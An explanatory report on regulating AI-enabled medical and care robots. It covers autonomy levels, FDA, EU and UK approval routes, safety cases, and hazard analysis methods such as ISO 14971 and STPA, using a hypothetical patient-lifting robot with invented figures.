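# Governing AI-enabled medical and care robots: safety cases before use and incident response after it

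## Robots in patient care and how they fail

Medical and care robots are powered machines that use sensors and software to do physical work on or near patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold there, cleared its first surgical robot in 1993 (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). Robots now assist surgeons, steer instruments into the lungs, retrain people to walk, carry supplies and keep care home residents company. Programmers once wrote every rule in their software by hand. Some manufacturers now use machine learning, which means training parts of the software on data, and nobody can fully predict how such software will respond to an unfamiliar image or an unusual patient.

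A fault in ordinary hospital software usually garbles or delays information, and staff often have time to correct it, but a fault in a robot can cut or drop someone. Governing these robots therefore means deciding what sellers and buyers must show before a robot touches a patient, and what anyone can still do after it has hurt one.

### Kinds of robot

Surgeon-operated robots are the most familiar. With Intuitive's da Vinci, the surgeon moves hand controls at a console to direct instruments inside the patient, and the machine performs no task by itself. Image-guided robots navigate using a map of the patient's body. Intuitive's Ion threads a thin tube deep into the lung so that a physician can sample a small nodule. Nodules shift between the scan and the procedure, and MedTech Dive reported that newer Ion software compares live images with the original plan and corrects the view along the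 route. Task-automating robots carry out a defined step themselves. Procept BioRobotics' AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet once the treatment map is complete.

Outside the operating room, the robots look quite different. Hocoma's Lokomat, a rehabilitation robot, moves a patient's legs in motorised braces on a treadmill. Robear, a patient-handling robot that the Japanese institute RIKEN showed as a research prototype in 2015, could lift someone out of bed and into a wheelchair. Aethon's TUG, a delivery robot, is a self-driving cart that carries meals, linen and medicines along hospital corridors. PARO, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia.

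Some of these robots don't use machine learning, but a motor strong enough to lift a person is dangerous either way. Robots can also injure people other than patients. A delivery cart, for example, can knock over a frail visitor.

### How much the robot does by itself

A robot's autonomy level is how much of a task it plans and carries out without continuous human control. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that splits control into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The paper also describes a simpler six-grade scale adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles. Lee and colleagues refined that scale for surgery and then graded the surgical robots they found in FDA records.

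| Level | Who does what | Robots found |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon works without robotic equipment | Outside the study |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon directly and continuously controls every movement; the robot may filter tremor or resist a wrong motion | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the settings and selects a preprogrammed action; the robot executes it | 4 |
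| 3, conditional autonomy | The software proposes plans for this patient; the surgeon picks or revises one; the robot executes it | 3 |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The software selects the plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot can finish without help | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The software plans and the robot operates without prior approval | 0 |

The researchers last searched three FDA databases in December 2023. They screened 37,981 device records and found 49 distinct robots that had gained a clearance since 2015. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1. Three were at level 3: one mills bone for hip and knee implants, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles.

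The 86% is a share of robot models, not operations, and the study grades each model by its most autonomous feature. One researcher did the screening. The study covers only surgical robots, so it offers no information about machines like Robear or TUG. The figure is also getting old, though *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, a Hamlyn Symposium panel outline, still uses it in the present tense.

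A robot's level of autonomy is separate from whether it uses machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA filings, and Think Surgical's TSolution One, the bone-milling robot at level 3, was not one of them. Manufacturers advertised machine learning in three more robots whose FDA summaries did not mention it. A regulator who looked only for "AI" would miss some of the most autonomous robots.

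The grade also depends on who assigns it. *Surgery 4.0* (2026), a paper on operating-room technology, puts robotic bone milling at level 4, stressing that the robot removes the tissue rather than a human hand. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3 because they reserve level 4 for software that also selects the plan. A hospital that hears "level 3" in a sales meeting should probably ask which of the four functions its surgeons would still perform.

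### What the FDA has cleared since

Surgeons operate many of the robots that have reached the US market since the count ended. CMR Surgical's Versius gained authorization in October 2024 (MedTech Dive), and Johnson & Johnson's OTTAVA followed in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). Medtronic's image-guided spine system, Stealth AXiS, won clearance in February 2026 (The Robot Report, *Medtronic earns FDA clearance for Stealth AXiS spinal surgery system*, 2026). In November, Medtronic (2026) announced that its Hugo robot, until then limited to urology in the United States, could also be used for general surgery.

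In two clearances from March 2025, the machine takes over part of the work. One went to the Maestro System from Moon Surgical, a Paris company. Maestro has two motorised arms that hold instruments and the laparoscope, the camera that surgeons pass through a small cut in the abdomen. Its new ScoPilot feature uses machine learning to find instrument tips in the video, and the arm then moves the camera to follow whichever tip the surgeon has chosen. In the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), a deputy office director at the FDA, describes the camera as moving "autonomously". Moon Surgical writes in its summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, that the surgeon "remains in control". Both descriptions are fair, because the software moves the camera but follows the tip the surgeon chose. This looks like level 2 under the definitions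 of Lee and colleagues, who placed an earlier robot with automated camera control at that level.

The other went to mBôs, a knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies. Zimmer Biomet, which has since bought Monogram, describes the robot as semi-autonomous (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). Monogram began a clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version in July 2025, after India had allowed a trial (Fierce Biotech, *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*). Zimmer Biomet plans to launch that version in late 2027 or early 2028, according to MedTech Dive. "Fully autonomous" is the company's own description, and a robot that still needed a surgeon to approve its plan would reach level 4 at most on Lee and colleagues' scale.

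In August 2026 ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, named seven teams that will share up to $175.3 million over five years. Four are building robots that travel through blood vessels to pull clots out of the brain, two are building tiny robots that work inside the body, and one, Kitware (2026), is building a simulator for testing the clot-removal robots before clinical studies. The programme aims to widen access to treatment. Only about 12% of the Americans who need clot removal after a stroke get it, and half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre. The milestones are more modest than the announcement's tone, and neither requires operating on a living patient. After 24 months the teams must show autonomous capabilities on a bench or in a biological model, and after 60 months they must show whole procedures in realistic models, animals or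 human cadavers.

The Hamlyn panel also discussed using a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) to control surgical robots from different makers. The panel left open whether hospitals could realistically use such a system in the 2030s. For now, surgeons still control the operation, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). The FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots leaves out autonomous ones, and the agency scheduled a workshop on them for December, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*.

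### From a sensor error to an injury

A knee surgery robot shows how these machines can hurt people. The mBôs hardware includes a robotic arm with a bone saw, an infrared tracker, a foot pedal and protective stops, according to Innolitics, a firm that indexes FDA summaries. The failure described next is hypothetical and involves a robot of this general type; it is not a report of anything mBôs has done.

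The tracker cannot detect bone, so it tracks reflective markers on pins that the surgeon has fixed to the thigh and shin. The software works out the bone's position from the markers, using a match with the patient's CT scan made at the start of the operation. If someone's elbow knocks the shin marker and shifts it by three millimetres, the tracker still measures the marker correctly, but the software's estimate of the bone's position is three millimetres off. The software then computes a cut for the wrong position, and the arm accurately makes that cut.

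A knock that throws off the robot's estimate of the bone's position may not trigger an alarm. The saw stays within its speed and force limits, and any boundary the software enforces shifts by the same error. The screen can show the blade exactly on the planned line because the display uses the same wrong estimate. A surgeon can catch the shift by touching a known landmark with a tracked probe, but only if the check comes after the knock and before the cut. Otherwise the first sign may be a poorly positioned implant, or pain months later. The surgeon can cut again or fill a gap, but cannot restore healthy bone that has been removed.

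The risks of autonomy that Agler lists include that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, and that people who handle a device less may lose track of what it is doing. A stop button is useful only if the user already knows that something is wrong.

The same sort of mistake could happen in Maestro. If ScoPilot follows the wrong instrument tip, the picture drifts, and the surgeon, who is watching it, will probably notice and take hold of the camera. The drift is a nuisance, and at a bad moment a danger, but it is visible and the camera can move back. Both failures begin with software misjudging where something is, but the damage depends on what the motor is holding, which is why Lee and colleagues caution that autonomy levels are not a full measure of risk.

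### Hazard, harm, risk and intended use

Safety engineers use standard terms to describe a case like this. A hazard is a potential source of injury, such as a powered saw that can move to the wrong place. Harm is the injury itself, in this case the lost bone. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare death and a common bruise can both deserve attention. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and it is never zero. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines these terms similarly but also counts damage to property and the environment as harm.

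None of these can be judged without knowing the intended use, which is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer offers the device. Statements of intended use can be very short. The one for Moon Surgical's Maestro is essentially to hold and position laparoscopes and laparoscopic instruments during laparoscopic surgery, and it stayed the same when the company added the machine-learning feature. A hospital may therefore learn very little from the label about how much the software now does.

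### The parties, and an example robot

Five parties come up repeatedly below. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device's design and for placing it on the market. The regulator, such as the FDA, decides whether to allow it on the market. The deployer is the hospital or care provider that puts the robot into use. The clinician works with the robot and need not be a surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that scrub nurses will supervise assistive robots and circulating nurses will coordinate delivery robots. The patient is the one who may be injured, and usually knows the least about the robot.

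The calculations use a single hypothetical robot, and all its numbers are invented. The robot helps patients stand up from bed. Padded arms support the patient's trunk, a camera and force sensors track the patient's posture, and machine-learning software controls when and how fast the robot lifts. One hospital's fleet performs 100 assisted stands a day, or 36,500 a year. A harmful fall is one that injures the patient.

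| Situation (all figures invented) | Harmful falls per 10,000 stands | Expected per year | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff help by hand | 2 | 7.3 | 50 days |
| The robot works as claimed | 1 | 3.65 | 100 days |
| The robot has a hidden fault | 10 | 36.5 | 10 days |

A working robot would spare this hospital between three and four harmful falls a year. A faulty one would add about 29. If *p* is the probability of a hidden fault, the robot's expected rate is 1 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* per 10,000 stands, which equals the manual rate of 2 when *p* is one ninth. So, on falls alone, a hospital that puts the chance of a fault above about 11% should go on lifting by hand. (Injuries to nurses' backs would shift that figure, and the example ignores them.)

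A nurse with a stop button also offers little protection when a patient falls. In free fall, a hip 0.9 metres above the floor reaches it in about 0.43 seconds. Real falls take somewhat longer because the legs slow the drop, but the nurse still has to notice, decide and press the button in that time, and stopping the motors does not by itself catch the patient.

### Proof before use and response after harm

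One approach is to require proof of safety before use. The manufacturer, and then the deployer, must show that the robot is acceptably safe before any patient depends on it, ideally in a safety case, which is a structured argument that ties each claim to evidence. Agler lists possible evidence, including bench tests, animal tests, clinical studies and trials of how people handle the device. Only this approach can prevent the first injury, which matters most when the injury is permanent. But testers mainly find the faults they look for, and rare faults take a lot of testing to find. The evidence can also be thin. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of their 49 robots. Delay also harms patients, since a hospital that waits a year for a sound robot has three or four more harmful falls than it would have had with the robot.

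The other approach is to respond after harm. Clinicians report injuries, investigators look for the cause, and the manufacturer recalls the device, which can mean correcting its software as well as removing it from use. This catches faults that nobody foresaw, in patients whom no trial enrolled. But it doesn't help the people already hurt, and it starts only when someone connects an injury with the machine. That connection is hard to make early with the example robot. Over its first ten days, or 1,000 stands, a faulty fleet has a 37% chance of causing no harmful fall (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If a patient does fall, the staff may well attribute it to chance, because lifting by hand also causes at least one harmful fall in about 18% of ten-day periods.

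## Work out which rules apply

How much a manufacturer must prove before selling a robot depends mainly on what it claims the robot is for. A company could sell the same motorised arms as an aid for patients or as general lifting equipment, and it would face different regulators, or almost none. To find out which rules apply, manufacturers must by law write down the intended use, decide whether that use makes the robot a medical device, find the risk class, and then look up what that class requires. A hospital can repeat these steps using the sales documents, and probably should, because it will learn which claims nobody outside the company has checked.

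### Write down the intended use

An intended use for the example robot might read: "helps adult inpatients who can bear part of their own weight to stand up from bed, with a trained nurse within reach". Each phrase narrows what the manufacturer has to prove. "Part of their own weight" excludes patients who would hang limp in the robot's arms, and "within reach" excludes a care home at night with one carer per floor. A hospital that uses the robot in those situations may have no evidence to support that use.

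Besides the label, the FDA can consider advertising and what salespeople tell customers, and EU law also counts promotional material. So a company that calls its robot a "mobility companion" but promises fewer falls after hip surgery has probably made a medical claim, even if it disclaims medical use in the small print.

Permission to use a robot for one purpose doesn't carry over to another. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), the FDA reminded doctors and patients that nobody had established the safety or effectiveness of surgical robots in mastectomy, although it had already cleared them for operations such as hysterectomy. The agency had also heard allegations that researchers were running mastectomy studies without the required oversight.

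### Decide whether the robot is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and it does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. The EU definition also covers compensating for an injury or disability. A surgical robot easily qualifies, and so does the example robot, because its users are patients who cannot safely stand up alone.

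Companion robots are harder to classify. The FDA does not actively regulate low-risk "general wellness" products, which only help people maintain a general state of health. Agler gives stress-management apps as an example. A robotic pet sold for company and relaxation could plausibly qualify, but not one sold to reduce agitation in dementia, because that is a claim to treat a symptom of disease. The maker of PARO, a robotic seal, chose to market it as a medical device in the United States, where it is a Class II biofeedback device. The example robot could not count as a wellness product because it can drop someone and so is not low-risk.

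A delivery cart usually falls outside device law. A cart that carries linen, for example, has no medical purpose in law, even if it works in a hospital. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, includes hospital transport systems and care robots in its list of medical robots, but that grouping makes sense for engineering and does not determine their legal status.

### Find the US risk class and the route to market

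The United States sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices are low-risk and need only general controls, which are basic duties such as registration, honest labelling and quality management. Class II devices are moderate-risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices are high-risk. A device's class largely determines which of three routes to market the manufacturer takes.

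The **510(k)** pathway, named after a section of the statute, is the usual route for Class II devices. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and the FDA then clears it. Surgeon-operated robots generally take this route. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* places them in Class II under a regulation for endoscopes and their accessories. That category poorly describes what a four-armed robot can do, but it includes devices that can serve as predicates.

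**De Novo.** A manufacturer can use this route for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and later companies can use the first device as their predicate. AquaBeam, the waterjet robot for prostate tissue, took this route in 2017. MIRA, a small robot for abdominal surgery, also took it. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* lists special controls that include tests of whether people can use the robot safely in every setting it is meant for. The label must also summarise the clinical testing, including adverse events, and state that nobody has evaluated the device for cancer outcomes such as survival or recurrence. The FDA can lift that last requirement if better clinical data arrive.

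Class III devices normally need **premarket approval (PMA)**. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical studies, rather than by comparing it with a predicate. Under a humanitarian exemption for conditions affecting fewer than 8,000 US patients a year, the manufacturer has to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

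Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so a Class II device may need a PMA. This doesn't always happen; Moon Surgical, for example, added camera-following software to its Maestro through a 510(k).

US rules put electrically powered patient lifts in Class II and generally exempt them from the 510(k) requirement. The example robot probably can't use that exemption to skip FDA review, because the exemption doesn't cover devices that work by a fundamentally different technology or have a different intended use, and the robot's software decides when and how fast to lift a patient. A 510(k) with a powered lift as predicate is possible, but De Novo looks more natural because an ordinary lift does not assess whether a patient is ready to stand. The manufacturer can ask the FDA before it builds the final version, and Agler gives 70 days as the usual wait for written feedback.

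SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper that the classes suit older technology because regulators designed them for devices whose functions stay fixed. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer get certain software changes authorized in advance.

### What substantial equivalence proves

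To find a device substantially equivalent, the FDA first checks that it has the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology is also the same, that is largely enough. If it differs, the manufacturer must show that the new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

This can be real evidence. A manufacturer may have to run bench tests, animal tests and sometimes clinical studies, and a robot that performs worse than its predicate should fail. But the evidence shows only that the robot compares well with a device already on sale, not whether patients do better with either device than with a surgeon or nurse working by hand. This reliance on comparison also helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no clinical test data for most surgical robots.

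Safety can also decline gradually when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests for a series of lifting robots cannot detect a 10% rise in harmful falls, and each new model happens to be 10% worse. After five such steps, the rate is 1.1 to the power of 5, or about 1.61 times the original. Harmful falls would have risen from 2 to about 3.2 per 10,000 stands, though every comparison would have looked acceptable. Real devices do not necessarily get worse like this, and many improve. A hospital can guard against the risk by asking for the absolute injury rate as well as the name of the predicate.

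### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA released draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, its term for surgeon-operated robots such as the da Vinci. According to Medmarc, it appears to be the first formal guidance on these robots from the FDA's device centre.

The FDA's 50-page draft guidance sets out what the agency wants to see in applications for surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its criteria for system stability, latency (the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument), instrument motion and position control, visualization, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilization, clinical data, labelling and training. Much of this concerns whether the robot accurately follows the surgeon's commands, which is the right focus for a robot whose surgeon controls every movement.

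The draft covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, interventional catheters and remotely operated systems. The FDA defines a system as remotely operated if the surgeon's console is outside the operating room, which would include a console next door. The FDA says some of its recommendations may still be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems.

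The boundary is hard to place for partly autonomous robots. A bone-milling robot, for example, cuts by itself while a surgeon watches, so it could be covered as a supervised robot or excluded as an autonomous one. Its manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA.

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final, and the guidance on robotic surgery devices is still a draft. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, make the text consistent with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Giving way very far on cybersecurity would be a mistake, since an attacker who takes control of a surgical robot can injure a patient directly. The request for consistency is easier to accept, because conflicting instructions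 cost money without making anyone safer.

The FDA lists surgical robots and AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance could therefore come by September 2027, though the list does not commit the FDA to that date.

### The workshop on autonomous and remote robots

The FDA scheduled a public workshop on the excluded systems for 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency posted its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), on 25 November, before the workshop took place, so it gives the purpose but no conclusions. The agency wanted to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about how these robots perform in use and how to weigh their benefits against their risks. Medmarc adds that the agenda included terminology,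 technical questions and future policy.

The workshop's scope is wider than surgery. The FDA describes its subject as robotic medical devices "designed to interact with patients", which would take in the example robot. Until policy follows, the maker of an autonomous lifting robot has the ordinary classes and routes to work with, and no guidance written for its kind of machine. (Readers searching for that policy should know that an executive order has US agencies replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so newer FDA documents may use either term.)

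### A two-axis scheme for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that suggests a way to sort risk by what software does. Generative AI models produce text, speech or other open-ended output, and a companion robot that talks could contain one. The scheme, which the FDA calls "a possible two-axis framework", is not policy. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects.

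Risk rises with how independently the software acts and with how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides independence into four steps: non-directive information, output that directs someone to act, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequences range from limited to severe.

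Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's own examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low on the grid, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department sits high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and has lobbied for parts of the FDA's paper, but its description of the axes matches the law firms' descriptions.

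The FDA is considering whether software that patients use directly is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also suggests that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. A companion robot could make that shift if a resident asked it about her tablets every evening. Adding "talk to your doctor" at the end would not help, because the agency would judge how directive the output is in substance.

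The example robot's lifting software may not be generative, so the paper might not apply to it, but placing the robot on the grid is still useful. The robot is nominally supervised because a nurse stands beside it, but a patient can fall faster than the nurse can react. For that moment, which matters most, the robot belongs near the fully autonomous end of the grid. It also belongs near the severe end, because the fall could break the patient's hip.

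Lenz compares the axes to the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, probability and severity, reasoning that harm becomes more likely as human oversight decreases. This is true but incomplete, because the grid doesn't include how often the software is wrong. The example robot would be in the same square whether it worked as claimed or had its hidden fault. The square is useful for deciding how much evidence to demand, but it can't replace that evidence.

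Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds other gaps. The FDA's paper does not settle which generative functions count as medical devices, match regions of the grid to particular amounts of testing, or relate the grid to Classes I, II and III. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to classify anything yet. The FDA also asks whether it should assess the competence of such devices, somewhat as doctors are assessed.

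Binding rules may not come soon. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance only years later. The FDA has also left open whether it would need new legal powers.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. For higher classes, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The manufacturer must meet general safety and performance requirements, manage risk and carry out a clinical evaluation. The evaluation can rely partly on clinical data from an equivalent device if the manufacturer shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar.

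Powered surgical robots usually fall into Class IIb because they act on the body in a potentially hazardous way. The example robot could fall into Class I, because EU guidance puts powered patient hoists in that class and software that drives a device takes the class of the device. A manufacturer could argue that its robot is a hoist and sell it without a notified body reviewing the machine-learning software. If the manufacturer claimed that repeated standing was a therapy, Class IIa or IIb would be more likely. The rules therefore seem to remove the outside check when the manufacturer claims less for the robot, which is perverse because the robot can drop someone in the same way under either claim.

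A device's class also affects how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to it. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act's product rules only if the device already needs a third-party assessment. The Act's duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight could therefore apply to AI in a Class IIb surgical robot, but they probably wouldn't apply to the example robot in Class I.

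Those duties now start later than the EU first planned. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, and the August date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The MDR applies in the meantime, so surgical robots are still regulated.

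The European Commission proposed a further change in December 2025, as part of a revision of the MDR. Medical devices would move to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, and the Commission could write AI requirements into device law instead. Manufacturers would deal with one main set of rules. Whether patients would lose protection would depend on those requirements. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change, manufacturers should plan for August 2028.

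The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, also covers hazards such as crushing, unexpected movement and failed controls. It is the main law for robots with no medical purpose. Makers of medical robots must meet machinery requirements where these are more specific than the MDR's own. The regulation also requires a third-party assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A delivery cart that relies on learned software to detect people might need this assessment, though its maker could argue that a model fixed after training no longer evolves.

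### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, which are based on older EU directives. Their four device classes are similar to the EU's. Manufacturers register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and devices above Class I need a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark under transitional arrangements. The government has moved the end dates before, so a buyer should check the current dates. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

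The example robot would probably be in Class I in Great Britain too, if its manufacturer presented it as a hoist. The manufacturer's own declaration could then be enough for a British hospital to receive a learning-based lifting robot.

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission wants responsibility to cover a system's whole life and everyone involved in using it. In practice, this would mean assessing both the model and whether particular staff are using it safely, in a particular place, for a particular purpose. Device classes are poorly suited to this because a robot's class is the same on a well-staffed rehabilitation ward as on an understaffed one at night.

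ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, adds a warning of its own. A "human in the loop" can become superficial when software has in practice already settled the decision and a person remains responsible only in name. That describes the nurse beside the example robot fairly well. The Commission can only recommend, however, and the 2002 regulations remain the law until the government changes them.

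### Robots that make no medical claim

Delivery and companion robots share corridors and bedrooms with frail people, but in the United States no regulator normally reviews them before sale. Workplace safety law covers hospital staff, and regulators can use consumer law against a dangerous product. In Europe and Britain, machinery and general product safety rules require manufacturers to sell safe products, but manufacturers usually assess safety themselves. These rules are unlikely to lead anyone to test what happens when a cart brings medicine to the wrong ward or blocks the way to a patient in cardiac arrest.

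An international standard, ISO 13482, fills some of the gap. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch things or exchange information, physical assistants that support a person's movement, and carriers that transport people. It deals with hazards such as moving parts, unstable robots, batteries, navigation errors and wrong autonomous decisions. Under the standard, manufacturers should first design hazards out, then add protective measures, then warn users about any remaining risks. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more generally.

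ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so it does not cover the example robot as described. It could apply if a company sold the same hardware to healthy older people as help with getting out of a chair. The standard is voluntary, and a company can often declare compliance without an outside test. ISO 13482 is an awkward fit for hospital carts, so their manufacturers may instead use ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Trained warehouse workers know to keep clear of these trucks, but hospital carts also move among patients, who may be confused and not know to do so.

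Companion robots leave a different gap because ISO 13482 is mainly about physical injury, which a soft robotic seal is unlikely to cause. The more serious risks may be bad health advice, emotional dependence or loss of privacy from a microphone in a bedroom. The EU's AI Act covers a little of this by requiring makers of conversational systems to let people know they are dealing with AI. A companion robot that reads emotions from faces or voices could also count as high-risk, even without a medical claim. A care home should not assume that a companion robot without a medical label has been judged harmless.

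The table gives the most likely classifications. A change in the intended use could move any of them.

| Robot | Medical device? | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-operated surgical robot | Yes | Class II; 510(k), or De Novo without a predicate | Usually Class IIb; notified body; AI Act duties from August 2028 if its AI is high-risk | Usually Class IIb; approved body or accepted CE mark |
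| Example robot (invented) | Yes | Probably Class II; De Novo or 510(k) | Class I if a hoist, IIa or IIb if a therapy | Much as in the EU |
| Delivery robot | No | No FDA review; workplace safety law | Machinery law; outside assessment possible for learned safety functions | Machinery safety law |
| Companion robot with no medical claim | No | No FDA review; consumer product law | Product safety law; AI Act if it converses or reads emotions | Product safety law |

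## Find the hazards

A written intended use determines the robot's class and is the starting point for finding hazards. The team should look for hazards before the robot is used with patients, while the design is still easy to change. The safety case will not cover any hazard the team misses.

### The ISO 14971 sequence

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer first writes down which risks it will accept. This makes it harder to bend the criteria later to suit the robot it has built. The standard requires these criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk, according to the identical edition adopted by AAMI (2019), a US standards body. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard and accept different numbers of falls.

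Next, the team identifies hazards and the events that could expose someone to them. In the standard, this exposure is a hazardous situation. The example robot's lifting motor is always a hazard, but one hazardous situation arises when it pulls on a patient whose feet are not flat on the floor. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the standard's working group, stresses that the team must consider the device both in normal condition and with a fault. The team must also consider predictable misuse, such as a nurse turning away to answer a phone.

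The team then estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. It can split the probability into P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the example robot lifts before the patient's feet are flat once in 1,000 stands, and one such lift in 20 injures the patient (both numbers are invented). P is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 0.5 harmful falls per 10,000 stands. This one situation would account for half the harmful falls expected from a robot that works as claimed.

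To evaluate the risk, the team compares it with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the team must reduce it, in the same order of preference as under ISO 13482. For the misplaced feet, the options might be:

1. A safer design, such as a sling that holds the patient's whole weight, so that the position of the feet matters much less.
2. A protective measure, such as a pressure mat that keeps the motor off until both feet bear weight.
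3. Information or training, such as an instruction to check the patient's feet. This is the weakest option because it works only if the nurse remembers it at each of 100 stands a day.

After adding a control, the team verifies that it works, estimates the risk again and checks whether the control has created new risks, such as a mat that someone could trip on. If the risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

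Finally, the team judges all the residual risks together. Five situations as risky as the misplaced feet might each look acceptable, but together they would cause 2.5 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, more than the 2 that occur when staff help patients by hand.

### Harm when nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally searched for hazards by asking how parts could fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the parts and work out what happens if each one breaks. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. These methods are good at finding a worn brake or a dead sensor, but they can miss harm that occurs when every part works as specified. The knee robot with the knocked marker was such a case, because the tracker, the software and the saw all worked correctly.

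*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on its landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is a way to find such cases. The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Next, the team examines how each control action, such as a command to a motor, could be unsafe. Last, it works out why each unsafe action might happen. Researchers have used STPA on surgical robots since at least 2015, when *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment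 of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* appeared.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the example robot's "lift" command.

| How the command is unsafe | What could happen (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Not given | The patient starts to rise, expecting support, and falls back |
| Given when it should not be | The robot lifts a patient whose foot is caught in a blanket |
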